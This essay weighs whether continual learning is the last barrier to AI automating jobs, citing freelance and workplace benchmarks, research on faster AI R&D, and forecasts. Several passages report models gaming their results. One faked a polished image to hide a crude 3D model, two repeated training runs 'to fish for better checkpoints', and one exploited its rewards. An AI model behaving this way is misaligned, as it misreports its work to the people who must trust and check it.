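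The great advantage of training in advance is that every copy of the model gets the skill. Greenblatt's name for this strategy is "learn once deploy many". Suppose it costs $1 million to teach a model any one body of knowledge. The cost per job depends on how many jobs use it:

| Knowledge | Jobs that use it | Training cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| How to use a spreadsheet | 10 million | $0.10 |
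| Bookkeeping for building firms | 20,000 | $50 |
| One firm's suppliers and preferences | 1 | $1,000,000 |

The numbers are invented, but no realistic change to them would make the last row cheap. Even if a coding agent could build the firm's private environment for $10,000, the firm would have to pay again whenever its suppliers or preferences changed.

Call centres provide good evidence that training AI on records of past work can replace some experience. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at a software company, where an AI tool trained on past conversations suggested replies. Agents using it resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, and the newest and least skilled resolved 34% more. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool.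 Its suggestions seem to have passed on what the best agents had learned. However, the company had a huge number of similar conversations to train the tool on, and a person still handled each customer.

Patel accepts that developers should teach common tools such as browsers in advance. In a December 2025 talk for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described a supply chain of companies that build environments where AI models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. But he thinks people underrate how many skills are particular to one company or situation, and he said that no predefined set of skills could automate even a single job.

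He also argued that developers have little reason to teach models to use Excel in advance if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not imminent if they won't. He made a similar argument about robotics. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so he thought a machine that learned like a person would largely solve robotics. Developers instead have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach robots to fold laundry.

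The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A firm whose employees learn quickly still prefers to hire people who already know Excel, and a developer that could train every copy at once has an even stronger reason to teach skills in advance. Spending on practice environments shows that they are worth the money now, which is compatible with many beliefs about what comes later. Waymo's driverless taxis also rely on skills the company develops centrally, which contradicts the claim that preset skills can't automate a single job. But developing those skills took more than a decade, even though driving follows much the same rules everywhere. If every occupation took that much effort, preset skills would automate jobs one at a time over decades.

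A firm can also reduce what the AI has to learn. The owner of the building company could write down which suppliers send duplicate invoices, or ask those suppliers to stop. This would help human clerks too, but many owners never do it because an experienced clerk copes without written rules. Such workarounds should spread first in large firms, where one set of rules serves hundreds of workers.

### Freelance projects with complete instructions

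Greenblatt claims that something other than learning on the job limits AI at most useful tasks. This is testable, because if he is right, AI should often fail at these tasks even when the instructions contain all the necessary information.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this. Its benchmark consists of 240 past projects bought from experienced freelancers, including product designs, animated videos, floor plans, games and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer at least 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. For each project, the AI gets the written brief and the client's files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agree with each other 94% of the time.

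The freelancer who did each project also supplied its brief and files, and the researchers checked that these contained enough information to finish it. The researchers left out work that involved talking to the client or being part of a team. An AI therefore needs to learn almost nothing about a particular workplace. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* adds that the projects are real commissions, whereas experts invented the tasks in two similar benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents.

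In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. These were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. The agents often failed for basic reasons. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 46% of the AI submissions, missing parts in 36%, unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. Some submissions had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. In other cases, a house looked different from one picture to the next.

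These results strongly support Greenblatt's view for the time when he was writing. An agent with a perfect memory of its client would still have delivered the eight-second video. An AI that suddenly gained continual learning in the form of better notes would have been ready for very little of this work then.

Scores have since risen very quickly:

| Date | Best model | Projects completed to standard |
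|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months because developers improved the models and the software around them. None of the projects required the AI to remember anything from the others.

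Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the software used for the July results. Each agent could operate more than 30 professional programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A separate AI critic reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The critic was especially useful because agents tended to overrate their own work.

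AI still can't reliably judge this work. The researchers built an automated evaluator and adjusted it until its scores for earlier models matched those of human evaluators. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, although people had accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen. To notice this, the evaluator would have had to open and inspect the 3D file, which is difficult for current agents.

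The index also gives little support to the idea that unreliability on long tasks is the main obstacle. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly for projects that took people longer, whereas they would have fallen if errors simply accumulated over time. The type of work mattered more than its length. Agents could finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music.

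The benchmark covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork, and firms already give freelance projects to outsiders, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI could take over 41.3% of remote jobs. The excluded work, such as managing a project or tutoring a client, probably depends more on getting to know people. Continual learning could therefore be unimportant for most of the benchmark and still essential in many permanent jobs.

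### Work at a real organisation

Epoch AI's test of its own work comes closer to a permanent job. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a staff member, tried to automate three of his own tasks. He chose tasks that he thought would expose different weaknesses in AI agents, including in long-term planning, creativity and taste, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get agents to do it by themselves. They failed at all three, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

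Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a larger test that followed in October, in which six leading models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would receive, and one attempt at each task without human help.

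The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. One weak part can spoil a whole task, as in the O-ring model.

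In November, Hong reported results for six newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models, however, analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. That is consistent with the difference between freelance projects and permanent jobs, since Epoch AI expects less of a contractor than of its own staff.

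The models came closest on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

### Which failures learning would fix

One way to sort these failures is to ask whether a skilled person would make the same mistake on their first day in the job. If so, the AI probably lacked local knowledge, and learning on the job would help. If not, it lacked some skill or care that good workers already have when they start.

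Even with a new client, a professional animator would not deliver eight seconds of video when asked for eight minutes. Nor would a professional deliver unusable files or mismatched pictures of a house. Better checking or better visual skills would prevent these mistakes without any knowledge of the client.

One research failure at Epoch AI is a less obvious case. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A new researcher could easily have set the limit too low, and would have learned from experience to raise it, but a good one would also have wondered why so many answers were missing. Failing to ask was the more serious mistake, and because it was an error of judgment, a note about token limits would not prevent similar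 ones.

Taste is harder to classify. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a chart with far too much information, while one of the organisation's designers made a clean and simple one. A new designer might also misjudge the house style at first, so feedback would probably help. However, the model already had the examples, and designers anywhere know that a crowded chart is hard to read. Epoch AI could have tested whether the model lacked taste or only familiarity with the house style by giving the same examples to a good designer from outside.

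Some failures come from a lack of lasting memory. The startup Andon Labs let a version of Claude manage a shop in San Francisco and its human staff. *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) recounts that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Claude was slow to act because the staff handbook had disappeared from its working memory. Claude eventually fired the employee, but a human manager would have noticed the pattern much sooner. Better memory would help with this problem, though Andon Labs noted several other limitations.

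| Failure | What the AI lacked | Would learning on the job fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Video far shorter than the client requested | Checking its work | Mostly no |
| Pictures that don't match each other | Visual skill | Mostly no |
| Faulty experiment presented as a discovery | Judgment | Only in part |
| Crowded chart despite examples of the house style | Taste | Probably in part |
| Store manager that lost the staff handbook | Lasting memory | Yes |
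| Podcast editor that never learns what the audience likes | Experience of the audience | Yes |

Most of the failures in these two work tests were not failures of local learning. But the tests were unlikely to find many such failures. A stranger can do a task that fits in a written brief, and neither test ran long enough to show the difference between an employee's first week and sixth month. The results are therefore good evidence that AI has other weaknesses, but poor evidence that weak learning is unimportant.

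The answer also depends on how well the AI can learn. People acquire nearly all their professional skills, including checking their own work, through practice and feedback. An AI that learned as well as a person could acquire its missing abilities the same way, going from a bad animator to a good one in about a year. Patel's comment about robotics relies on this idea. Readiness would hardly matter for such an AI, but it would matter a great deal for one that only kept better notes, because an AI can look up what a client wants in its notes but can't easily get from them the skill to produce it.

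Even a model that learns well would need to recognise good work, so one that rates its own output above better human work would need frequent correction.

### Earlier abilities that seemed to be the last

In his June 2025 essay, Patel named reliable computer use as an obstacle besides learning. AI would need it to prepare his firm's taxes, and he gave even odds that AI could do so by 2028, four years before his date for human-level learning on the job.

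Six months later, Patel conceded in his Dwarkesh Podcast talk that such lists tend to be incomplete. He said that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Researchers had since solved general understanding, learning from a few examples in the prompt, and reasoning, which he and others had considered sufficient for human-level AI, but most knowledge work remained unautomated. He expected the same to happen again. By 2030, he thought, developers would have made significant progress on continual learning and would earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but they would still need "X, Y, and Z" to automate the rest.

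This seems to conflict with his earlier prediction of a huge discontinuity once someone solved continual learning. The two are compatible if significant progress by 2030 still falls well short of human-level learning, which he thought might take another five to ten years. But if X, Y and Z are separate abilities, even an AI that learned as well as a person might not be able to do most jobs.

A crude calculation gives a sense of how much the record should lower confidence. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed as

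(successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

If three abilities were each supposed to be the last bottleneck and none was, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/5 chance that the next one is. This estimate depends heavily on which abilities count as earlier bottlenecks, and the abilities are not repeated trials of the same thing. Still, someone who was equally confident all three times and wrong each time should hesitate before making the claim a fourth time.

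Those who think a single missing ability holds back automation can reply that continual learning differs from earlier candidates in two ways. People proposed the earlier ones before anyone had tried to employ AI, whereas Patel proposed continual learning after trying to use AI for a particular job and seeing that it didn't improve. Learning is also the ability that people use to acquire the others. This second argument is weaker because it once applied to reasoning too. An AI that could reason about anything might have been expected to work out the rest of a job for itself, but models that reason very well still cannot.

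The record gives much stronger reason to doubt that a missing ability is the last barrier to automation than to doubt that it is necessary. General understanding was necessary for nearly all office work but turned out not to be enough. The same may be true of continual learning. An AI might never become a good video editor without it, and learning continually might still not give an AI the judgment to run a research project.

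Even minor gaps in AI's other abilities could make the jump in automation much smaller, because they compound. If AI became able to learn on the job but still lacked four other abilities, each required by an independently random 20% of jobs, only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of jobs could be automated.

Recent evidence suggests that important gaps remain but are harder to name. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He writes that it still falls well behind people in some important part of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. He adds that most jobs involve more than using a computer.

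AI research provides a more precise example. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether leading models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's method, a model teaches itself using its own earlier mistakes. The leading models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the gain from the paper's method. A lack of local knowledge can't explain much of this shortfall, because the task was to find something new that would be useful to any developer.

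Epoch AI has begun to automate its work one task at a time. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task. They expect other tasks to follow as AI meets the standard for each. This happened without any breakthrough in learning, and it is what the threshold model predicts when tasks differ widely in what they require.

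This kind of progress leaves less for a later breakthrough to automate, but it also brings AI much closer to doing the jobs that do depend on local learning. In October 2025, a model that could learn about its clients would still have failed at nearly all of the freelance projects, even with perfect instructions. By November 2026, a model with that ability could have done professional-quality work on two-fifths of them.

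## Whether the missing ability would arrive suddenly

A breakthrough in continual learning could automate many jobs at once only if AI went quickly from learning poorly to learning well enough for most of them. If that improvement took ten years, employers would automate the least demanding jobs long before the most demanding ones.

### Why a worse version usually comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the standard argument for a gradual arrival. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. Christiano applied this to AI as a whole, arguing that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly less intelligent one that already transforms the world almost as much.

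Christiano also turned the idea into a testable forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, so he expects growth to become extraordinary before it becomes explosive. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

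The argument combines two claims, that a worse version of the ability comes first and that it is worth nearly as much as the full one. The first can be true even if the second is false. For example, nine-tenths of a bridge is cheaper and quicker to build than a whole one, but nobody can use it to cross the river.

The claim about timing already holds for continual learning, since chatbots that keep notes are a worse version of an employee who learns. The claim about value is less certain. Suppose the accounts clerk's job involves 200 local rules, and the owner of the building firm makes five corrections a week. A clerk who learns a rule from one correction would know them all after 40 weeks. An AI that needs ten corrections per rule would take nearly eight years, and many of the rules would have changed by then, so it would be worth much less than a tenth as much to the firm even though it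 learns a tenth as fast as the clerk.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, suggests measuring how sudden an advance is by counting the years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If an ability had been rising by 10 points a year and a new method added 50 points at once, the method would have delivered five years of progress. The group reviewed the arguments for expecting a large jump of this kind in AI and found none of them convincing, so it relied on the rate of such jumps across all technologies, which it considers extremely low. It still treats the question as open because many people who have studied it disagree. The review was last revised in May 2020, before today's AI agents existed.

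### The case for a last missing part

People who expect a jump often compare intelligence to a machine with a missing gear. A watchmaker can improve a watch's other parts for years without the hands moving, and the watch will keep excellent time once the last gear is added. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes general intelligence this way, as becoming far more powerful when its last missing part is added. In Kremer's terms, the missing gear is a task with a quality of zero, which makes the whole product worthless however good the other tasks are.

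The usual evidence for a missing gear comes from evolution. A human brain is built much like a chimpanzee's and is about three times the size, yet people do science and chimpanzees do not. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page of notes on the argument, suggests that some added part made human intelligence much more general. However, being slightly better at science did not help apes survive or reproduce, so natural selection would not have favored a series of gradually better scientists. AI companies earn money from every useful improvement, so they have a reason to build and sell the intermediate versions.

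AI Impacts also considered what it calls payoff thresholds, where a technology improves steadily but becomes far more useful when it crosses a certain level. This pattern fits continual learning better than the gear does, because AI already has a weak form of continual learning. Christiano could therefore be right about the ability, and jobs could still become automatable suddenly. The speed of that change would depend on how long AI takes to get from the level of the clerk who needs ten corrections to that of the clerk who needs one.

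*EdgeBench*, a benchmark from Seed, the research arm of the Chinese company ByteDance, gives a rough indication of how long that might be. It has 134 tasks that would take a human expert an average of 57 hours each, and it gives agents feedback as they work. The agents' average performance across the tasks rises along a smooth S-shaped curve. Across successive generations of leading models, learning speed has doubled roughly every three months.

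At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes about ten months, and an AI that started at a hundredth of the human speed would catch up in 20 months. Smooth progress can therefore take an AI from useless to competent between one annual budget and the next. The clerk's job may not follow the same trend, though, since an AI would get far less feedback from the owner than from the benchmark. Averaging over many tasks can also hide sudden improvements on individual ones.

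### Early forms of continual learning

Patel expects continual learning to arrive in a poor form and improve slowly. In his December 2025 talk for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and that it would be real progress. He thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

Patel also expected rivals to catch up quickly. Once one company had made some progress, others could try the feature, work out how it was built, and release a slightly better version. He accepted that a complete solution appearing suddenly would decide the race, but he thought this would not happen. People had expected other advantages, such as data from a chatbot's users, to keep one company ahead, yet competition had become fiercer. He said the three leading companies changed places every month or so.

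Like Patel, Kokotajlo expects a worse version first, but he expects the wait for a good one to be at most a tenth as long. *AI 2027* places the makeshift method of retraining on recent work, first weekly and then daily, in early 2027. More elegant and effective methods replace it around the middle of that year.

Cursor already retrains its Composer model several times a day, more often than the scenario assumes. But each update teaches the model only a little, so update frequency is a poor guide to how close a model is to learning like an employee. How much the model learns from each hour of work is more informative.

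The clearest evidence of an early form of continual learning improving comes from Epoch AI's board game, where the change was abrupt. In July 2026, Epoch AI found that recent models outscored those of a year before only because they played better from the start, and saw no sign that they had become better at learning while playing. By October, several models were improving with practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* now reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. On this test, AI went from no measurable learning to learning almost as much as humans within about five months.

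That looks like the arrival of a missing ability, but other abilities may explain part of it. In the July tests, Epoch AI gave models an expert's strategic and tactical advice, and they still achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives out of 21. A later, more detailed guide helped more. The earlier models wasted so many cards that their days in the game ended early, which limited how much any lesson could help. If a model's notes had improved steadily throughout the year, its scores would still have stayed flat until it could play well enough to use the notes, and then risen quickly.

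An employer might see the same pattern. An AI could get better at learning for years without becoming a better clerk, because it lacked the skill to use what it had learned. Once it gained that skill, it could seem to have acquired the ability to learn all at once.

Epoch AI's way of measuring learning could also exaggerate how much the human players learned, although Epoch AI saw none of them treat the unscored early games as throwaways. The test covers only the first five days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25.

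### What happened after GPT-3 and o1

Language models have gained two broad abilities since 2020 that writers might once have called missing abilities. One is in-context learning, which OpenAI demonstrated in May 2020 with GPT-3, a model that could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Patel considers this the best guide to how continual learning will develop, because GPT-3's performance was remarkable, yet nobody would say OpenAI had solved in-context learning.

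GPT-3 could read about 2,000 tokens at a time. By early 2026, according to Transformer, several models could read one to two million, or 500 to 1,000 times as many. Models also got better at using what they read, though they still miss details in long texts. Despite this rapid growth, the ability is still improving more than six years after it was first impressively demonstrated.

Copying GPT-3 took a little over a year. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released Jurassic-1, a model of about the same size, in August 2021. Part of the delay was due to the cost of training such a large model at a time when few companies had tried.

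The other ability is extended reasoning. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method.

Epoch AI tracks this period with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score:

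| Model | Company | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 |

Google's model passed o1 about three and a half months after o1's release, though by less than the margin of error. OpenAI retook the lead 16 days later. This closely matches the rapid copying that Patel expects for continual learning.

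Since September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning. The six-point gain from o1-mini to o1 took three months, but would have taken a year at the slower rate. By AI Impacts' measure, the sudden part of the advance was therefore about nine months of progress. Extended reasoning had a larger effect over time, because the best models kept improving at the faster rate.

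If continual learning followed this precedent, its first version would be useful but limited, rival developers would have their own versions within months, and AI would improve faster from then on. Automation would speed up, but most jobs would not be automated at once.

There are two reasons for caution. A benchmark index gives credit for partial success, while an employer may not hand over a job until AI can do all of it, so a modest acceleration in the index could still produce a sudden jump in automation. Also, neither ability was the last one AI lacked, and if automation depends on a final missing ability, we would expect only modest effects from the ones before it.

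### Whether AI could do the research itself

In both cases, human researchers did most of the work. Continual learning could arrive faster if AI does the research, because years of progress could fit into months. Like other abilities, it would still improve through a series of weaker versions, but over a shorter time.

In December 2025, Patel called this idea "super implausible" because an automated researcher that lacked a child's basic ability to learn would have to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also thought that AI companies did not believe in the idea themselves, since they were paying to teach models how a consultant makes slides, a skill that isn't needed to automate AI research. That spending is weak evidence, because a company might sell slide-making models to pay for the research.

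In his comments on Patel's first essay six months earlier, Kokotajlo had said he expected AI to become a superhuman programmer in early 2028. Progress in AI methods would then accelerate, and accelerate again once AI had automated the rest of the research. Inventions that seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would instead arrive later in 2028. He described continual learning as his only serious disagreement with Patel, and gave a 50% chance that AI would have it by the end of 2028.

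Events have weakened Patel's objection. AI without human-like learning has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so long human failure on a problem doesn't mean that such AI can't solve it. Patel now expects current methods to automate AI research, and he expects the faster research to produce the missing abilities. His original objection still applies to problems whose answers nobody can check quickly.

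Evidence that AI is speeding up research has become much stronger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast the company's models were improving. A team with access to internal data worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that, on well-specified tasks, the models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

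The figure rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, where scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

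Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing further over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He says that, by naive extrapolation, AI might be less than a year from improving itself without human help.

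A small experiment supports the same conclusion. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

To see what such acceleration could do, take Patel's five to ten years as an amount of research measured at the old pace. If research now runs at twice that pace and the pace keeps doubling every year, the amount done after *t* years is

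work = (2 ÷ ln 2) × (2^*t* − 1)

| Pace of research | Time for 5 years of work | Time for 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 5 years | 10 years |
| Twice the old pace | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Twice the old pace, doubling every year | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

In the bottom row, the difference between Patel's lower and upper estimates shrinks from five years to about eight months, so someone who badly underestimated the difficulty would be wrong by less than a year. Worse versions would still come first, but employers would have little time to use one before the next replaced it.

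Such growth can't continue if part of the work can't be sped up, and testing may be one such part. To find out whether an AI keeps learning over six months in a job, researchers have to observe it for six months or build a convincing simulation of the job. If a fifth of the work couldn't be sped up, Patel's range could not fall below one to two years, however fast AI did the rest.

Invention may be another missing ability. Owen and Bye's experiment is especially relevant because the human method that the models had to match was a way for a model to learn from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. Sol seems to have achieved even this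 small improvement by copying methods already available to it. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A human researcher would therefore have to check everything such a system reported, so it would save less time.

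Two newer models were probably trained on the paper but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the paper's method without mentioning where it came from. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build the method but stopped after several experiments gave discouraging results. So the models lacked new ideas and also had trouble making a good idea work.

These results are compatible with METR's because AI can make research much faster by improving things researchers already know how to measure, even if it rarely invents a method that changes the field. Anthropic described its own position similarly in June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The company said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

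How soon AI research could produce human-level learning therefore depends on whether such learning requires a major change of approach. In August 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Lambert thinks that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The recent gains in Epoch AI's board game support both views, because the gains came from models that were better at taking and using notes.

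Others expect that new ideas will be needed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was "three or four or five" major papers away. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of Nested Learning, doubted that his own architecture was enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. In his view, a system that learned like a person would have to keep its old memories, gather its own training data from new experiences, and work out what problem it was trying to solve. If four or five inventions are still missing, Owen and Bye's results suggest that people would have had to come up with most of them in 2026. But they tested only one invention, and models have improved since.

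### How the predictions have fared

Several people have put dates on the arrival of continual learning, and the earliest of those dates has almost passed.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | A satisfying solution in 2026 | Not achieved for long jobs |
| Patel | A partial version in 2026, well short of human level | Broadly correct |
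| *AI 2027* | Makeshift retraining in early 2027, better methods by the middle of the year | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo | Even odds by the end of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Patel | Even odds of human-level learning on the job by 2032 | Not yet due |

Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast, predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to Transformer. He didn't define "satisfying", so people can reasonably disagree about whether the prediction has come true. Someone who wanted agents that take useful notes and improve over a few days of practice could cite as evidence the text games and Epoch AI's board game, where the best models now perform almost as well as people.

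The forecast looks wrong if the test is whether AI can do a job. In November, Patel still could not use GPT-6 as a video editor. Epoch AI tested six models, and none met its standard for employees. These failures have several causes, but no experiment has shown an AI that keeps improving at a job for months, as Patel's human editors did. The products that update their weights also don't meet Liu's conditions. Cursor's engineers, for instance, had to step in when Composer learned to exploit its rewards.

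Patel's forecast of a partial version has done better. Agents such as Claude Cowork and Codex carry written lessons from one task to the next, and Composer's weights change while it is in use. This was a fairly safe prediction, because "partial version" is loosely defined. His more informative prediction was that such products would leave most of the problem unsolved, and so far they have.

The later forecasts depend heavily on the speed of research. METR thinks AI has sped up Anthropic's work in general by a factor of about 1.7. If progress on continual learning has sped up by the same factor and gets no faster, Patel's five to ten years from December 2025 would become roughly three to six, ending between late 2028 and late 2031. The early end of that range matches Kokotajlo's date, and the late end is still a little before 2032. Patel's own forecast has also moved earlier, since he now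 expects superintelligence by 2030, and it would presumably be able to learn a job.

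## How fast automation would follow once the ability exists

Even when an AI can learn a job, the job isn't automated until an employer adopts the AI. In the threshold model, employers' delays had a standard deviation of three years, which made automation almost as gradual after a sudden advance in AI's abilities as after a slow one. With a standard deviation of six months, the share of jobs automated would rise from 10% to 90% in 1.4 years rather than 7.7 if jobs had similar thresholds, and in 5.3 years rather than 9.2 if their thresholds varied widely. The average delay doesn't affect these figures. If every employer waited exactly five years, automation would start five years later but be just as sudden.

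### Skipping the intermediate stage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, argued for fast adoption in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read any of the company's documents. To get much value from such a system, a firm has to do a lot of tedious work changing its procedures and building software around it. An AI that could serve as a drop-in remote worker would need far less of this. Aschenbrenner thought developers might produce one before firms had finished integrating the weaker systems. The economic value of AI would then jump, which he likened to a sonic boom.

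A firm that expects drop-in AI workers soon has a reason to put off integrating today's AI. Suppose integration costs $1 million and takes a year, then saves $500,000 a year until a drop-in worker makes it obsolete. The firm loses $500,000 if the drop-in worker arrives two years after the project starts, and gains $1 million if it arrives after five. Firms that expect the breakthrough within three years would therefore wait, which would make the jump in automation larger when it came.

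Many firms have started using AI without waiting for the missing abilities, especially in programming, which even Patel treats as an exception to his claim that AI is not yet widely useful. Some of their spending would also help them use a drop-in worker, which would need access to the same files and accounts. The jump Aschenbrenner describes also requires more than one new ability, since his drop-in worker can learn about the company, work on a problem for weeks and use a computer as a person does.

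A commenter on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* points out that AI might also do much of the integration work. If connecting a firm's systems takes 2,000 hours of engineering, one engineer needs about a year, but fifty capable agents could do it in a 40-hour week. The firm would still need someone to decide which records the agents may see and to approve the result.

### The comparison with immigrants

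Byrnes asks people who expect slow adoption to consider how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately. In a comment on the same essay, he says that forecasts depend on whether one compares AI to new technologies, which take decades to spread, or to capable immigrants, who can start contributing within years, months or even weeks. He argues that an AI that could look for opportunities and learn what they required would be more like the immigrant. His argument is explicitly about future AI, since he thinks such a system still requires a fundamentally new kind of learning algorithm.

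Patel makes the same comparison in his December 2025 talk for the Dwarkesh Podcast, and calls slow adoption "cope for missing capabilities". He expects AI workers to be easier to take on than people. They could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes, and the firm would avoid much of the risk of a bad hire because it could copy a model it had already tested. He adds that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, while AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude lower. By the 2025 figures in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), the gap was closer to three orders. That is still enormous, but it shows only that AI was doing little of this work, which could be due to either weak abilities or slow adoption.

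One reader objected to Byrnes that the typical immigrant doesn't integrate in months. Someone who moves countries to run a trading desk at a major bank may do so, but finding odd jobs is a much lower standard. In a Social Science Space interview (2020), Phyllis Tharenou and Carol Kulik discuss their review of studies of skilled migrants, who frequently report bad experiences at work that make it harder for them to become insiders. These migrants have human-level learning, so the ability to learn doesn't guarantee quick acceptance.

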